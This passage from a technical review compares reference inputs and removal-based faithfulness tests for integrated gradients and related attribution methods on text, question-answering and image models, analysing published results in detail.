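The zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word, but Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it isn't a valid input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) measured how replacing randomly chosen tokens affects a classifier's accuracy. For the language model BERT on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. The experiment tested replacement values rather than reference inputs, but a zero reference uses the same replacement at every position.

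Padding tokens extend short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. The model normally ignores them, which makes padding a natural way to represent missing words. When padding serves as the reference, however, the model has to process it, and its embedding is not guaranteed to be neutral. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect instead that training does alter it.

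The unknown-word token stands for any word outside the vocabulary. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) recommends it as a replacement value because it keeps the other words in their places. In one example sentence, deleting "is" raised the attention between two neighbouring tokens to 0.12, while replacing it with the unknown-word token raised it only to 0.08. The drawback of using this token as a reference is that current models split unfamiliar words into known pieces, so it rarely or never appears in training and its embedding may mean little.

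Models in the BERT family learn language by guessing words hidden behind a mask token. Enguehard argues that the mask should be about as close to one word as to any other, because it has replaced words of every kind. But a model trained to fill gaps may also fill them during attribution. If the mask hides "great" in an otherwise glowing review, the model can infer a positive word from the context, and "great" will look unimportant. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* prefers the unknown-word token for this reason. This is less of a problem when the reference masks every word, because there is no context left to infer from. But BERT's training hides only about 15% of the tokens in a passage, so a fully masked review is also an unusual input.

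The average embedding of the whole vocabulary is the text counterpart of an average colour. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared it with zero, padding and mask references in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. The average embedding doesn't favour any single word, but it gives a rare word piece as much weight as "the" and, like the zero vector, doesn't correspond to an actual word.

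### A path through real words

One response to the gaps between words is to keep the reference and bend the path. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, used padding as the reference and built a path that stays close to real words:

1. Start at the word to be scored and find its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one as the next anchor. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in step 3.
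3. Adjust any of the anchor's numbers that fall outside the range between the current word and the reference. The adjusted anchor is the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has m points.

The score for each number in the embedding is then the sum, over the path, of the gradient at one point times the distance to the next:

φᵢ ≈ Σₖ ∂f(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, and a related model called RoBERTa, each trained separately on three sets of film reviews: SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. On DistilBERT and SST2, the greedy path cut the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. By their count, the new method beat integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations of model and data.

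Most of this benefit remains when the path passes through random words instead of words of similar meaning. Sanyal and Ren also chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary and measured log-odds, the average change in the logarithm of the predicted class's probability when padding replaces the top 20% of words. A more negative number is better. On DistilBERT and IMDB, integrated gradients scored −0.446, the random anchors −0.834 and the best version of the method −0.878. Random anchors gave about 90% of the best version's improvement over integrated gradients.

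The method also lacks a convenience of integrated gradients, where adding steps along the straight line brings the sum of the scores closer to f(x) − f(x′). Here, adding anchors lengthens the path and makes the sum less accurate, so Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between the anchors. Like points on the straight line, these midpoints may not match any word.

### The mask reverses the order

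Enguehard repeated these experiments with padding as the reference and then with the mask. The table shows comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on SST2. Comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted probability falls when the 20% of words with the highest attribution scores are removed, so higher is better.

| Method | Padding reference | Mask reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (no chosen reference) | 0.112 | 0.112 |
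| DeepLIFT | 0.053 | 0.170 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.191 | 0.303 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 0.466 | 0.473 |

Changing the baseline from padding to the mask changes how the methods rank, even though the classifier, sentences and formulas stay the same. Discretized Integrated Gradients, which uses a bent path instead of a straight one, scores higher than integrated gradients with padding (0.310 to 0.251) but lower with the mask (0.384 to 0.445). DeepLIFT has the lowest score of all the methods with padding, but with the mask its score more than triples and passes that of gradient × input.

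Changing the baseline from padding to the mask reverses the ranking of integrated gradients and its discretized version on comprehensiveness in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Some of the gaps are tiny. For RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes with padding, integrated gradients scores 0.151 and the discretized version 0.153. The largest gaps come from integrated gradients improving with the mask. For DistilBERT on IMDB, its score rises from 0.186 to 0.534, while the discretized version's rises only from 0.297 to 0.304.

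Enguehard takes the reversal as evidence that the gaps between words don't matter much. A narrower explanation fits the numbers equally well: the path through real words may partly correct for a padding reference, and so help less when the reference is better. Similarly, the spectral path for images did much better than integrated gradients with a black reference, but barely better with a blurred one.

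Small gaps in these tables deserve little weight. For RoBERTa on IMDB, both papers used padding as the baseline, yet Sanyal and Ren found integrated gradients ahead of the greedy version, 0.226 to 0.198, and Enguehard found it behind, 0.169 to 0.187.

### Did the test change as well?

Gradient × input offers a way to check the comparison. Its built-in reference is zero, so switching from padding to mask should leave its scores, and its test results, exactly as they were. Its log-odds nevertheless change:

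| Model and data | Log-odds, padding tables | Log-odds, mask tables | Comprehensiveness, padding tables | Comprehensiveness, mask tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | −0.402 | −0.412 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| RoBERTa, SST2 | −0.318 | −0.199 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| BERT, SST2 | −0.454 | −0.263 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| BERT, IMDB | −0.654 | −0.291 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.806 | −0.438 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

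The most likely explanation is that the replacement value changed along with the reference. In Sanyal and Ren's definitions, which Enguehard follows, log-odds is computed by replacing the top words with padding, and comprehensiveness by deleting them. If Enguehard's program used one setting for both the reference and the log-odds replacement, log-odds would shift and comprehensiveness would not, which roughly matches the table. Enguehard doesn't say which token the test used, so this is an inference.

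Comprehensiveness is therefore the cleaner measure of the reference's effect. For gradient × input, it changes by at most 0.009 across the nine combinations, far less than the gain of 0.194 for integrated gradients on DistilBERT and SST2, so the reversal still holds after this check. The log-odds columns show the reversal less clearly because they mix a change of reference with a probable change of test.

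### Sequential Integrated Gradients and occlusion

Sequential Integrated Gradients, Enguehard's own method, has the highest comprehensiveness in all nine combinations with padding and in seven of the nine with the mask. It scores one word at a time. To score "great" in "This movie is great", it uses "This movie is" followed by a mask as the reference, so only the last word's embedding changes along the path. Enguehard wanted to avoid sentences in which every word is blended with the reference.

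By Enguehard's own version of completeness, the scores for the numbers in a word's embedding add up to

f(x) − f(x with that word masked)

This is occlusion with the mask as the filler. The method then divides every word's score in the sentence by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore ranks words exactly as occlusion does, apart from the error of using a finite number of steps. At 50 steps per word, a sentence of 25 words takes 1,250 gradient calculations, whereas occlusion needs 26 runs of the model and no gradients. Enguehard did not compare the method with occlusion.

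The equivalence helps explain the method's strong results, because a test that removes words should suit a method that scores words by removing them. It also explains why the choice between padding and mask matters less here, since the reference is missing only one word and stays close to a normal sentence. On DistilBERT and SST2, the method's lead over integrated gradients is 0.215 with padding and 0.028 with the mask. The choice can still affect the method's own score, though. On RoBERTa and IMDB, its comprehensiveness rises from 0.291 with padding to 0.404 with the mask.

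### How neutral is each reference?

Sinha Roy and Kundu tested whether the mask and padding tokens meet the condition that a model's output should be near zero at the reference. They fed a model texts of different lengths, each made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens.

| Length in tokens | Output for padding | Output for mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
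| 10 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.07 | 1.05 |

Some values exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities and are presumably logits. Of the two references, only the mask comes close to zero for texts of 25 tokens or more. Neither reference is neutral for very short texts.

At 100 tokens, replacing padding with the mask changes the sum of the scores by 1.05, or about 0.01 per token on average. If every word shared this change equally, it would seldom move a word into or out of the top 20%. The mask's advantage in Enguehard's tables probably comes more from the gradients along the path than from the output at its starting point.

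A classifier with two logits favors neither class when the logits are equal, so a logit near zero for one class doesn't by itself make a reference neutral. The table reports only one number for each reference, so it doesn't show whether the two logits are equal. A more direct check is whether the model gives each class a probability of about one half.

Sinha Roy and Kundu's method places evenly spaced points on the straight line, moves each to a nearby real word, and switches the reference to the mask. Their comparison doesn't separate the change of path from the change of reference, because the integrated-gradients scores they print for SST2 are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. On DistilBERT and SST2, their method reaches a comprehensiveness of 0.389, against 0.248 for integrated gradients with padding. But Enguehard got 0.445 from ordinary integrated gradients with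 a mask, and his scores are higher for all six combinations of model and film-review data that the two papers share. This comparison is rough, since the papers used different samples of IMDB and may have removed words differently, but it shows no benefit from the new path beyond that of the mask.

### A model on which the mask did worst

Aghababaei and colleagues found the opposite order on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that scores texts for agency, or how strongly the language expresses pursuing and achieving goals. They compared zero, mask, padding and average-embedding references on tweets about COVID-19, sentences from IMDB reviews, sentences from stories about verbal abuse, and tweets of only a few words.

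The differences were small, but the mask consistently did worst on comprehensiveness. It also did worst on sufficiency, the change in the output when only the top-scoring words remain, at least when few words were kept. The other three references were about equal. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector because its output was the closest to zero at every text length except about 10 to 20 tokens.

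Sequential Integrated Gradients brought almost no improvement either. It improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. It took 4.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for integrated gradients. This version used a zero reference, so it amounts to occlusion that replaces each token with a zero vector.

The mask helped integrated gradients on all three of Enguehard's RoBERTa classifiers, so the type of network can't fully explain the disagreement. The tasks differ, since BERTAgent produces a score on a continuous scale, while a sentiment classifier's probability flattens near 0 and 1. Aghababaei and colleagues also ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, so their test removes words that lower the output along with words that raise it. Neither difference clearly accounts for the result. It is safest for a developer to recheck a reference on each new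 classifier, even if it worked on another.

### Models that write from left to right

GPT-style models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, so most of them have no trained mask token. For these models, Enguehard suggests padding as the baseline, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or the zero vector. Some also lack a padding token. GPT-2 came without one, and users commonly use its end-of-text marker instead, which already has its own meaning.

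*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) still used the zero vector as its baseline. It applied integrated gradients to two Phi-3 models that had to label a text as "Evaluation" (from a test) or "Deployment" (from real use). It attributed the difference between the two labels' logits along a 50-step path from a grid of zeros, then discarded the scores for the instructions and kept only those for the text. If the zeros also replaced the instructions, as the description suggests, the path began at an input without the instruction to choose between the labels. Keeping the instructions fixed and replacing only the text would have better matched the study's focus on the text.

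*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients from a zero reference performs poorly on large language models. In its example, the method gave so much credit to the earliest tokens that it obscured "Columbia", the word that determined the prediction. The paper attributes this to large gradients near the zero end of the path, which dominate the average even though the inputs there are least like real text. The only evidence is an illustration, and it uses an unusual score. The paper takes the length of each token's vector of scores instead of their sum, so large positive and negative values both raise the result instead of canceling.

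A model can avoid the problem if its training gives it a way to represent missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model trained to restore text in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", and even a fully masked passage is a normal input. Madsen and colleagues use a fully masked passage as the reference for integrated gradients and point out that left-to-right models have no trained equivalent.

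They also say that the path runs through states the model encountered in training. That is true of the path's two ends, but the model is never trained on embeddings partway between the mask and a word, so Sanyal and Ren's objection still applies there. The results also don't show how much the trained mask helps, because the four interpretability measures all concern the model's internal concepts and none compares references.

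For a diffusion model, the reference can also remove only the part of the input that the user is asking about. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the prompt and leaves the partly written answer unchanged. At each stage of generation, the scores add up to the prompt's effect on the log-probability of the target text. A negative score means that a prompt token made that text less likely.

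The developer of an ordinary sentiment classifier can also get a trained reference by including reviews with missing words in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* recommends this for anyone who plans to explain a model by removing words. This training has to happen before the model goes into use, because an attribution for a retrained classifier doesn't explain the old one's predictions.

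## Attributions for question-answering models

Unlike a sentiment classifier, which reads a single text, a question-answering model reads a question plus an image, table or passage that holds the answer. Anyone computing an attribution therefore has to decide which of these inputs to leave empty in the baseline.

Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a banana and answers the question "What colour is it?" These are its probabilities for "yellow":

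| | Photograph | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Empty question | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the baseline blanks only the question, the word attributions sum to 0.6 and every pixel scores zero. If it blanks only the image, the pixel attributions sum to 0.3. If it blanks both, the word and pixel attributions together sum to 0.8. Completeness holds in all three cases, but the attributions explain a different change in the model's output in each case.

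The output to explain also varies. Some models choose from a fixed list of answers, which gives one probability to explain. Many passage-reading models instead predict where the answer starts and ends, which gives two outputs and two attributions. A language model writes its answer token by token, and the user can explain one token, a phrase or the whole response.

### Predicting a failure and then causing it

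In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied integrated gradients to three models, which answered questions about images, tables and passages respectively. Their baseline replaced the question with padding but kept the image, table or passage, because they wanted to study only the question words. For the table model, they also set to zero some extra inputs that flag columns matching the question, since the baseline would otherwise still have contained information about the question.

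The image model chose among 3,000 answers and was right 61.1% of the time. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very", but the attribution gave high scores to only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". Replacing "symmetrical" with "spherical" didn't change the answer. Across many questions, generic words like "what" and "there" often scored high, while informative nouns often scored low.

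Mudrakarta and colleagues left out questions whose answer stayed the same when the question was empty, because there was little change to explain. The model got many answers right from the image alone, keeping 44.3% of its original accuracy when every question was empty. It kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, but this result is less striking given that most of that accuracy required no words at all.

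They then used the attributions to write attacks. They combined generic words with high scores into phrases that add nothing to a question, such as "in not many words". As a control, they wrote similar phrases, such as "tell me", from words with low scores. In the table's accuracy figures, a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right with every phrase in the set.

| Model | No added phrase | High-scoring words | Low-scoring words |
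|---|---|---|---|
| Images, three phrases in each set | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Tables, two phrases in each set | 33.5% | 5.6% | 27.1% |

With two more phrases built from high-scoring words, the table model's accuracy fell to 3.3%.

The table model answers by choosing a sequence of operations, and the attributions showed which words triggered each one. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", the word "gold" triggered the operation "first", which picks the first row. The answer was right only because the table listed the countries in order of rank. On a version of the test set with altered tables, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

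For the passage model, they started from an existing attack that adds a misleading sentence to the passage. They expected the attack to fail more often if the added sentence left out a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question. In 1,000 attempts, attacks that left out such a word succeeded 37% of the time, and the others succeeded 60% of the time. Adding the missing word made some failed attacks succeed. For example, when the question was "Who was Count of Melfi", a sentence about the mayor of Bracco didn't fool the model, but one about the mayor of Melfi did.

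Unlike a removal test, this test uses the attributions to predict how the model will behave on new inputs, and running the model on those inputs can prove the prediction wrong. The new inputs are made of ordinary words, so no replacement value can favour one method. The attributions also give a developer a list of suspect words.

The study can't rank attribution methods, because it used only integrated gradients with one kind of reference, and occlusion might have found the same trigger words. The researchers also wrote the phrases by hand, and "in not many words" is an odder way to begin a question than "tell me". That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the ordinary phrase "what is the answer to" cut the image model's accuracy to 31.7% on its own. A fair comparison would turn each method's scores into phrases by the same fixed rule and compare how much the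 phrases reduce accuracy. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) applied the approach to models meant to help blind people, but it also used questions written by hand and integrated gradients with an empty question as the reference.

### A learned replacement

In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) studied a 24-layer BERT model that finds answers in passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. In their main example, the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage names the practice sites and hotels of both teams. Integrated gradients spread its scores over the text with no clear pattern. The researchers suspected that the cause was the baseline, a vector of zeros, which they considered unsuitable for word embeddings.

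Their own method, DiffMask, learns its replacement vector. Small classifiers read the model's hidden states and decide for each token whether to keep it (zᵢ = 1) or replace it with a learned vector b (zᵢ = 0):

x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b

Training adjusts b and the classifiers to replace as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. A token's score is the probability that the method keeps it. In the Broncos example, DiffMask kept the question, the word for practising in both sentences, and the names that were possible answers. It could also show when the model ruled out a candidate, which took 13 to 16 layers for the Broncos' hotel.

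An exact search for the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction instead kept the answer and discarded nearly everything else, including the question. This doesn't show that the model ignored the question when given the full text, because a model given only the answer has nothing else to select.

None of this confirms the suspicion about the zero vector, because De Cao and colleagues didn't try integrated gradients with another reference, and DiffMask differs from integrated gradients in much more than the replacement. When they trained the mask on the Broncos example alone, rather than on the whole data set, the result resembled that of the search. A learned replacement, unlike a reference with no signal, can even carry the answer itself. In a sentiment example, training on one sentence produced a vector so specific to that sentence that the method could replace every hidden state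 and still preserve the prediction. This is much harder when thousands of examples share the same vector.

The comparison on SQuAD is also visual and covers only a few examples, so it mostly shows that DiffMask's attributions look more plausible. De Cao and colleagues have firmer evidence from a small network that decides whether one digit occurs more often than another in a list. They worked out from its structure that the credit should fall equally on every occurrence of the two digits. They then measured each method's distance from this answer, which was 0.27 for both integrated gradients and the exact search, and 0.00 for DiffMask. The network was built to be easy to understand, so the result may not carry over to a 24-layer one.

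Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested their method on SQuAD. The method moves the points on the path to nearby words and uses the mask token as its baseline. They explained the start and end positions of the answer separately for 950 questions, and measured comprehensiveness by removing the half of the tokens with the highest attributions.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, start | Comprehensiveness, end | Sufficiency, start | Sufficiency, end |
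|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.472 | 0.491 |
| Discretized Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.735 | 0.523 | 0.531 |
| Sinha Roy and Kundu's method | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.446 | 0.468 |

Higher comprehensiveness scores and lower sufficiency scores are better. Discretized Integrated Gradients does worse than integrated gradients in every column, although it did better on SST2 sentences in the same paper. A ranking from sentiment classifiers therefore may not hold for question answering.

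The new method leads in every column, but its advantage in comprehensiveness is at most 0.013. Removing half of a passage often damages the answer whichever half is removed, so methods have little room to differ. As in the sentiment tests, the lead can't be credited to the path alone. The new method's attribution scores are also less complete than they should be. In the median case, their sum differed from the change in output by about 19%, compared with about 37% for Discretized Integrated Gradients.

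### Answers written by language models

More recent comparisons use models that write their answers. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested nine sets of attribution scores, one of them random, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their data sets included BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Their tests set token embeddings to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. They adjust the scores so that every method removes the same expected share of the text. Higher values are better on both of their measures.

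The ranking of the methods differed between the two models. On one, the plain gradient had the best sufficiency, 0.384, while ReAGent, which replaces words with another model's predictions, had 0.310. On the other, ReAGent came first with 0.407 and the plain gradient had 0.356. DeepLIFT beat integrated gradients on both measures for both models, but by as little as 0.004. Integrated gradients also ran with only 16 steps, fewer than its developers recommend.

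Another problem is that comprehensiveness on BoolQ can exceed 1. Huang and Chan divide the change in the output by the change that an all-zero input causes. On one model, random attribution scores reached 1.888, higher than the 1.574 for attention weights, so removing some of the words moved the output further, on average, than removing all of them. This can happen if the model's answer to an empty input is already close to its answer to the real one, which makes the divisor tiny. Mudrakarta and colleagues avoided a similar problem by leaving such questions out.

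Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compared integrated gradients with methods that remove whole sentences from the prompt. They used MorehopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and school maths problems with the filler "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. For the maths problems they also measured coverage, the share of real sentences that receive roughly an equal part of the credit. These are the results of four methods on Qwen 3 8B:

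| Method | Coverage, maths (higher is better) | Deletion, maths (lower is better) | Deletion, MorehopQA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.204 | 0.395 |
| Context length probing | 0.423 | 0.161 | 0.249 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 0.202 | 0.307 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.305 |

Integrated gradients ranks first on coverage and last on both deletion scores. The deletion test replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as context length probing and sentence replacement do to compute their scores. Integrated gradients used the same token as its reference, so a mismatched token can't be why it ranks last on deletion. A more likely reason is that it changes the whole prompt at once, while the other three methods, like the test, remove sentences and leave the rest of the prompt intact.

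Coverage is also biased, because it favors attributions that spread credit evenly. Walker and Ewetz count a real sentence as covered if its share of the credit is between half and one and a half times an equal share among the real sentences. An attribution that gave every sentence the same score, including filler, would therefore get a perfect score as long as the filler sentences didn't outnumber the real ones. Integrated gradients may have done well partly because it spreads its scores widely, which also made it look uninformative in the Broncos example. On Llama 3 8B, however, its coverage was 0.160, the lowest of the four.

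When a model writes out its reasoning, a sentence in the prompt may affect the answer only through an earlier step of that reasoning. Walker and Ewetz trace credit back through those steps. This improved the deletion score of integrated gradients on MorehopQA from 0.395 to 0.361, but sentence replacement scored better even without this tracing.

In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the log-probability of the whole response, including its reasoning. To build the reference, they replace only the chosen context or question tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, keeping the rest of the prompt and the response fixed. Their method resembles DeepLIFT but adds a rule for products, which break DeepLIFT's completeness. When both factors change, the rule multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's values at the reference and the input. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂),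 with reference (0, 0) and input (2, 1), each factor rises from 0 to 1, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the output's change of 1.

On MoreHopQA with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had a deletion score of 0.070 (lower is better), compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace, which traces credit through the response, and 0.286 for AttnLRP. DeltaTrace also led FlashTrace on HotpotQA by 0.028 to 0.033, though on only 48 questions. When the task was to look up eight items in a long text, FlashTrace did better, with 0.352 to DeltaTrace's 0.429. Liang and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients or the original DeepLIFT, so these results don't show how much the new rule for products helps.

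End-of-sequence tokens in the middle of a prompt are also an unusual input. Madsen and colleagues would call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the input and training has prepared the model for the changed inputs. A good deletion score is evidence for only the first condition.

### Words and image patches in one ranking

When a model reads both images and text, an attribution method can rank the image patches alone or together with the words. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of ranking on Qwen3-VL-8B in *Tracing the Evidence*. On MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at the image, AttnLRP had a better insertion score than FlashTrace when only image patches were ranked (0.563 to 0.555), but FlashTrace had the better score when words were included (0.554 to 0.529). A method can order the patches well but still rank them too low relative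 to the words.

Yuan and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the image and the text each matter as a whole. They replace the image, the text and then both with padding, and use Shapley values to split the combined effect. In the banana example, with probabilities instead of the log-probabilities they use, the image would get ½ × (0.3 + 0.8 − 0.6) = 0.25 and the question 0.55, so the patches would share 31% of the credit. On average over six data sets, this step raised their method's insertion score for the joint ranking only from 0.602 to 0.610. It does not change the order of the patches relative to each other.

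The split between image and text also depends on the choice of baseline image. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) measures the same kind of split with integrated gradients, but its baseline replaces the user's text with padding and the image with a black one. It keeps the prompt's structural tokens unchanged, so they get no credit. Replacing a photograph taken at night with a black image removes much less than replacing one taken in daylight, so the image's share may be smaller even if the model relies on it just as much.

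## Tests that remove or restore features

Most of the rankings quoted so far come from removal tests. Researchers often use them because the tests require neither human labels nor a known correct attribution. But the tests require a replacement value for the removed features, and that value can determine which attribution method ranks highest, even for a model with two features.

### The procedures

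Deletion has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
2. Put the replacement value in place of the highest-ranked feature, or the top few per cent, and record the output.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the original input is left.
4. Plot the recorded outputs and take the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the output fell early. Insertion starts with every feature replaced and restores the original features, highest-ranked first, so a large area is good. If both tests use the same replacement value, an image with its top 30% of features restored is identical to one with its bottom 70% removed. Insertion therefore produces the same curve as deleting the lowest-ranked features first, but in reverse.

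Reporting only the area under a deletion curve can hide the curve's shape. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), which calls the deletion procedure pixel-flipping, compares integrated gradients with occlusion and LRP. Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest made the output fall fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. The review connects this to adversarial examples, inputs in which a few altered pixels fool the network. For a developer who reads only the top ten words, the start of the curve matters most.

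Tests for text usually remove a fixed share of the words. Let p be the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and q the percentage of words removed or kept:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the top q%)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(only the top q%)

log-odds = log [ p(x with the top q% replaced) / p(x) ]

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, low sufficiency and strongly negative log-odds. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) averages the first two measures over q = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, while other papers use a single value such as 20.

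Despite its name, the log-odds metric uses probabilities, not odds: it is the natural log of the new probability divided by the old one. If removing the top words lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and log-odds is −1.1. If the probability falls to 0.03, comprehensiveness rises only to 0.87, but log-odds drops to −3.4. A few texts with very large proportional falls can therefore dominate an average of log-odds.

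### How the replacement value picks the winner

The model f(a, b) = 2a + 5b outputs 13 at the point (4, 1). Gradient × input ranks a first, with scores of 8 for a and 5 for b, while the plain gradient ranks b first, with scores of 2 for a and 5 for b.

If a test sets removed features to zero, removing *a* reduces the output by 8 and removing *b* reduces it by 5. If the test instead lowers each removed feature by 1, removing *a* reduces the output by 2 and removing *b* still reduces it by 5. The table adds up the outputs after each deletion step, as a simple substitute for the area under the curve.

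| Replacement | a first (gradient × input) | b first (plain gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 5 + 0 = 5 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Lower by 1 | 11 + 6 = 17 | 8 + 6 = 14 |

Lower scores are better, so gradient × input does better when the test sets features to zero, and the plain gradient does better when it lowers each feature by 1. Insertion ranks the methods the same way, by 21 to 18 with zeros and by 24 to 21 with reductions of 1. Both tests are sound, but setting features to zero measures what each one contributed relative to zero, while lowering them by 1 measures how the output responds to equal changes.

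Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. When the test replaces features with zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best deletion scores. RISE scores a feature by the model's average output over random masks that keep that feature. All four methods rank features by weight times value, wᵢxᵢ, if integrated gradients and occlusion also use zero as their baseline.

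The second proposition is that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best deletion scores when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. This has the sign wrong. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it changes the output by +wᵢ/2 on average, and removing features with large positive weights raises the output. In the example, the gradient removes b first, which gives average outputs of 15.5 and 16.5. Removing a first gives 14 and 16.5, so the gradient's order is the worst possible.

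The proposition holds if the test subtracts the noise. Starting with b then gives 10.5 and 9.5, compared with 12 and 9.5 for starting with a. The broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because the best method still depends on the replacement.

Their experiments use a different kind of noise replacement, which replaces the pixel's value entirely with noise. For a linear model with noise between 0 and 1, this lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5) on average. Integrated gradients with a reference input of 0.5 everywhere then gives the best ranking, which may differ from both rankings in the propositions.

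### Why a matching reference helps

That result holds for any replacement value. In a linear model, replacing feature i with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is also the score integrated gradients gives the feature when the reference input is r. A method whose reference equals the test's replacement value therefore ranks the features in the best possible order for that test.

The toy whale detector, (1 − A) + B, shows how an attribution's score depends on whether the test's fill color matches the attribution's reference. For a whale with a black back (A = 0) and a white eye patch (B = 1), a black reference gives all the credit to B. If the test also fills removed pixels with black, replacing A changes nothing and replacing B lowers the logit by 1, so the attribution gets the best possible score. If the test fills them with white, replacing B changes nothing and replacing A lowers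 the logit by 1, so the same attribution gets the worst possible score.

Features interact in deep networks, so matching the reference input to the replacement values no longer guarantees the best score, but it still tends to help. The deletion curve starts at the output for the original input and ends at the output for an input made up of replacement values. The scores of any complete method add up to the difference between the outputs for the original and reference inputs, which equals the total change along the curve when the reference is made up of the same replacement values, but is otherwise a change that the test doesn't measure.

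Interactions between features can also give different attributions the same test score. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), replacing either feature with zero first reduces the output to zero, so the deletion score is the same whether x₁ or x₂ gets all the credit.

Occlusion has a more direct advantage when it replaces features with the same filler as the test, because the first deletion step then repeats occlusion's own calculation. Huang and Chan make a similar point about Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing features. They argue that, in theory, it should be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that track the predicted probability. This claim is too strong when features can substitute for each other, as "great" and "superb" can in the same review, because zeroing either one alone changes little.

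Huang and Chan instead record how often the predicted class flips as they remove 5% of the tokens at a time. They expect this to weaken the advantage, since even a large change in probability doesn't count unless it changes the predicted class.

A replacement value that differs from one method's reference may be closer to another's. For example, the average colour that Kavak and Wachinger use differs from their black reference but is close to the centre of their Gaussian one. The most informative comparison would test every combination of reference and replacement value and report all the results.

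### Eleven replacement schemes on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues changed only the test. They computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the default settings of one software library for every method. They then repeated the scoring with 11 ways of replacing pixels:

| Kind of replacement | Schemes |
|---|---|
| One colour | zero, a random colour, the data set's average, the data set's median, the image's own average |
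| Noise | uniform, bell-curve |
| Shuffled pixels | across the whole image, within a small area |
| Scrambled frequencies | shuffled strengths, shuffled phases |

The method in the last row treats the image as a sum of wave patterns and shuffles either the waves' strengths or the positions of their peaks.

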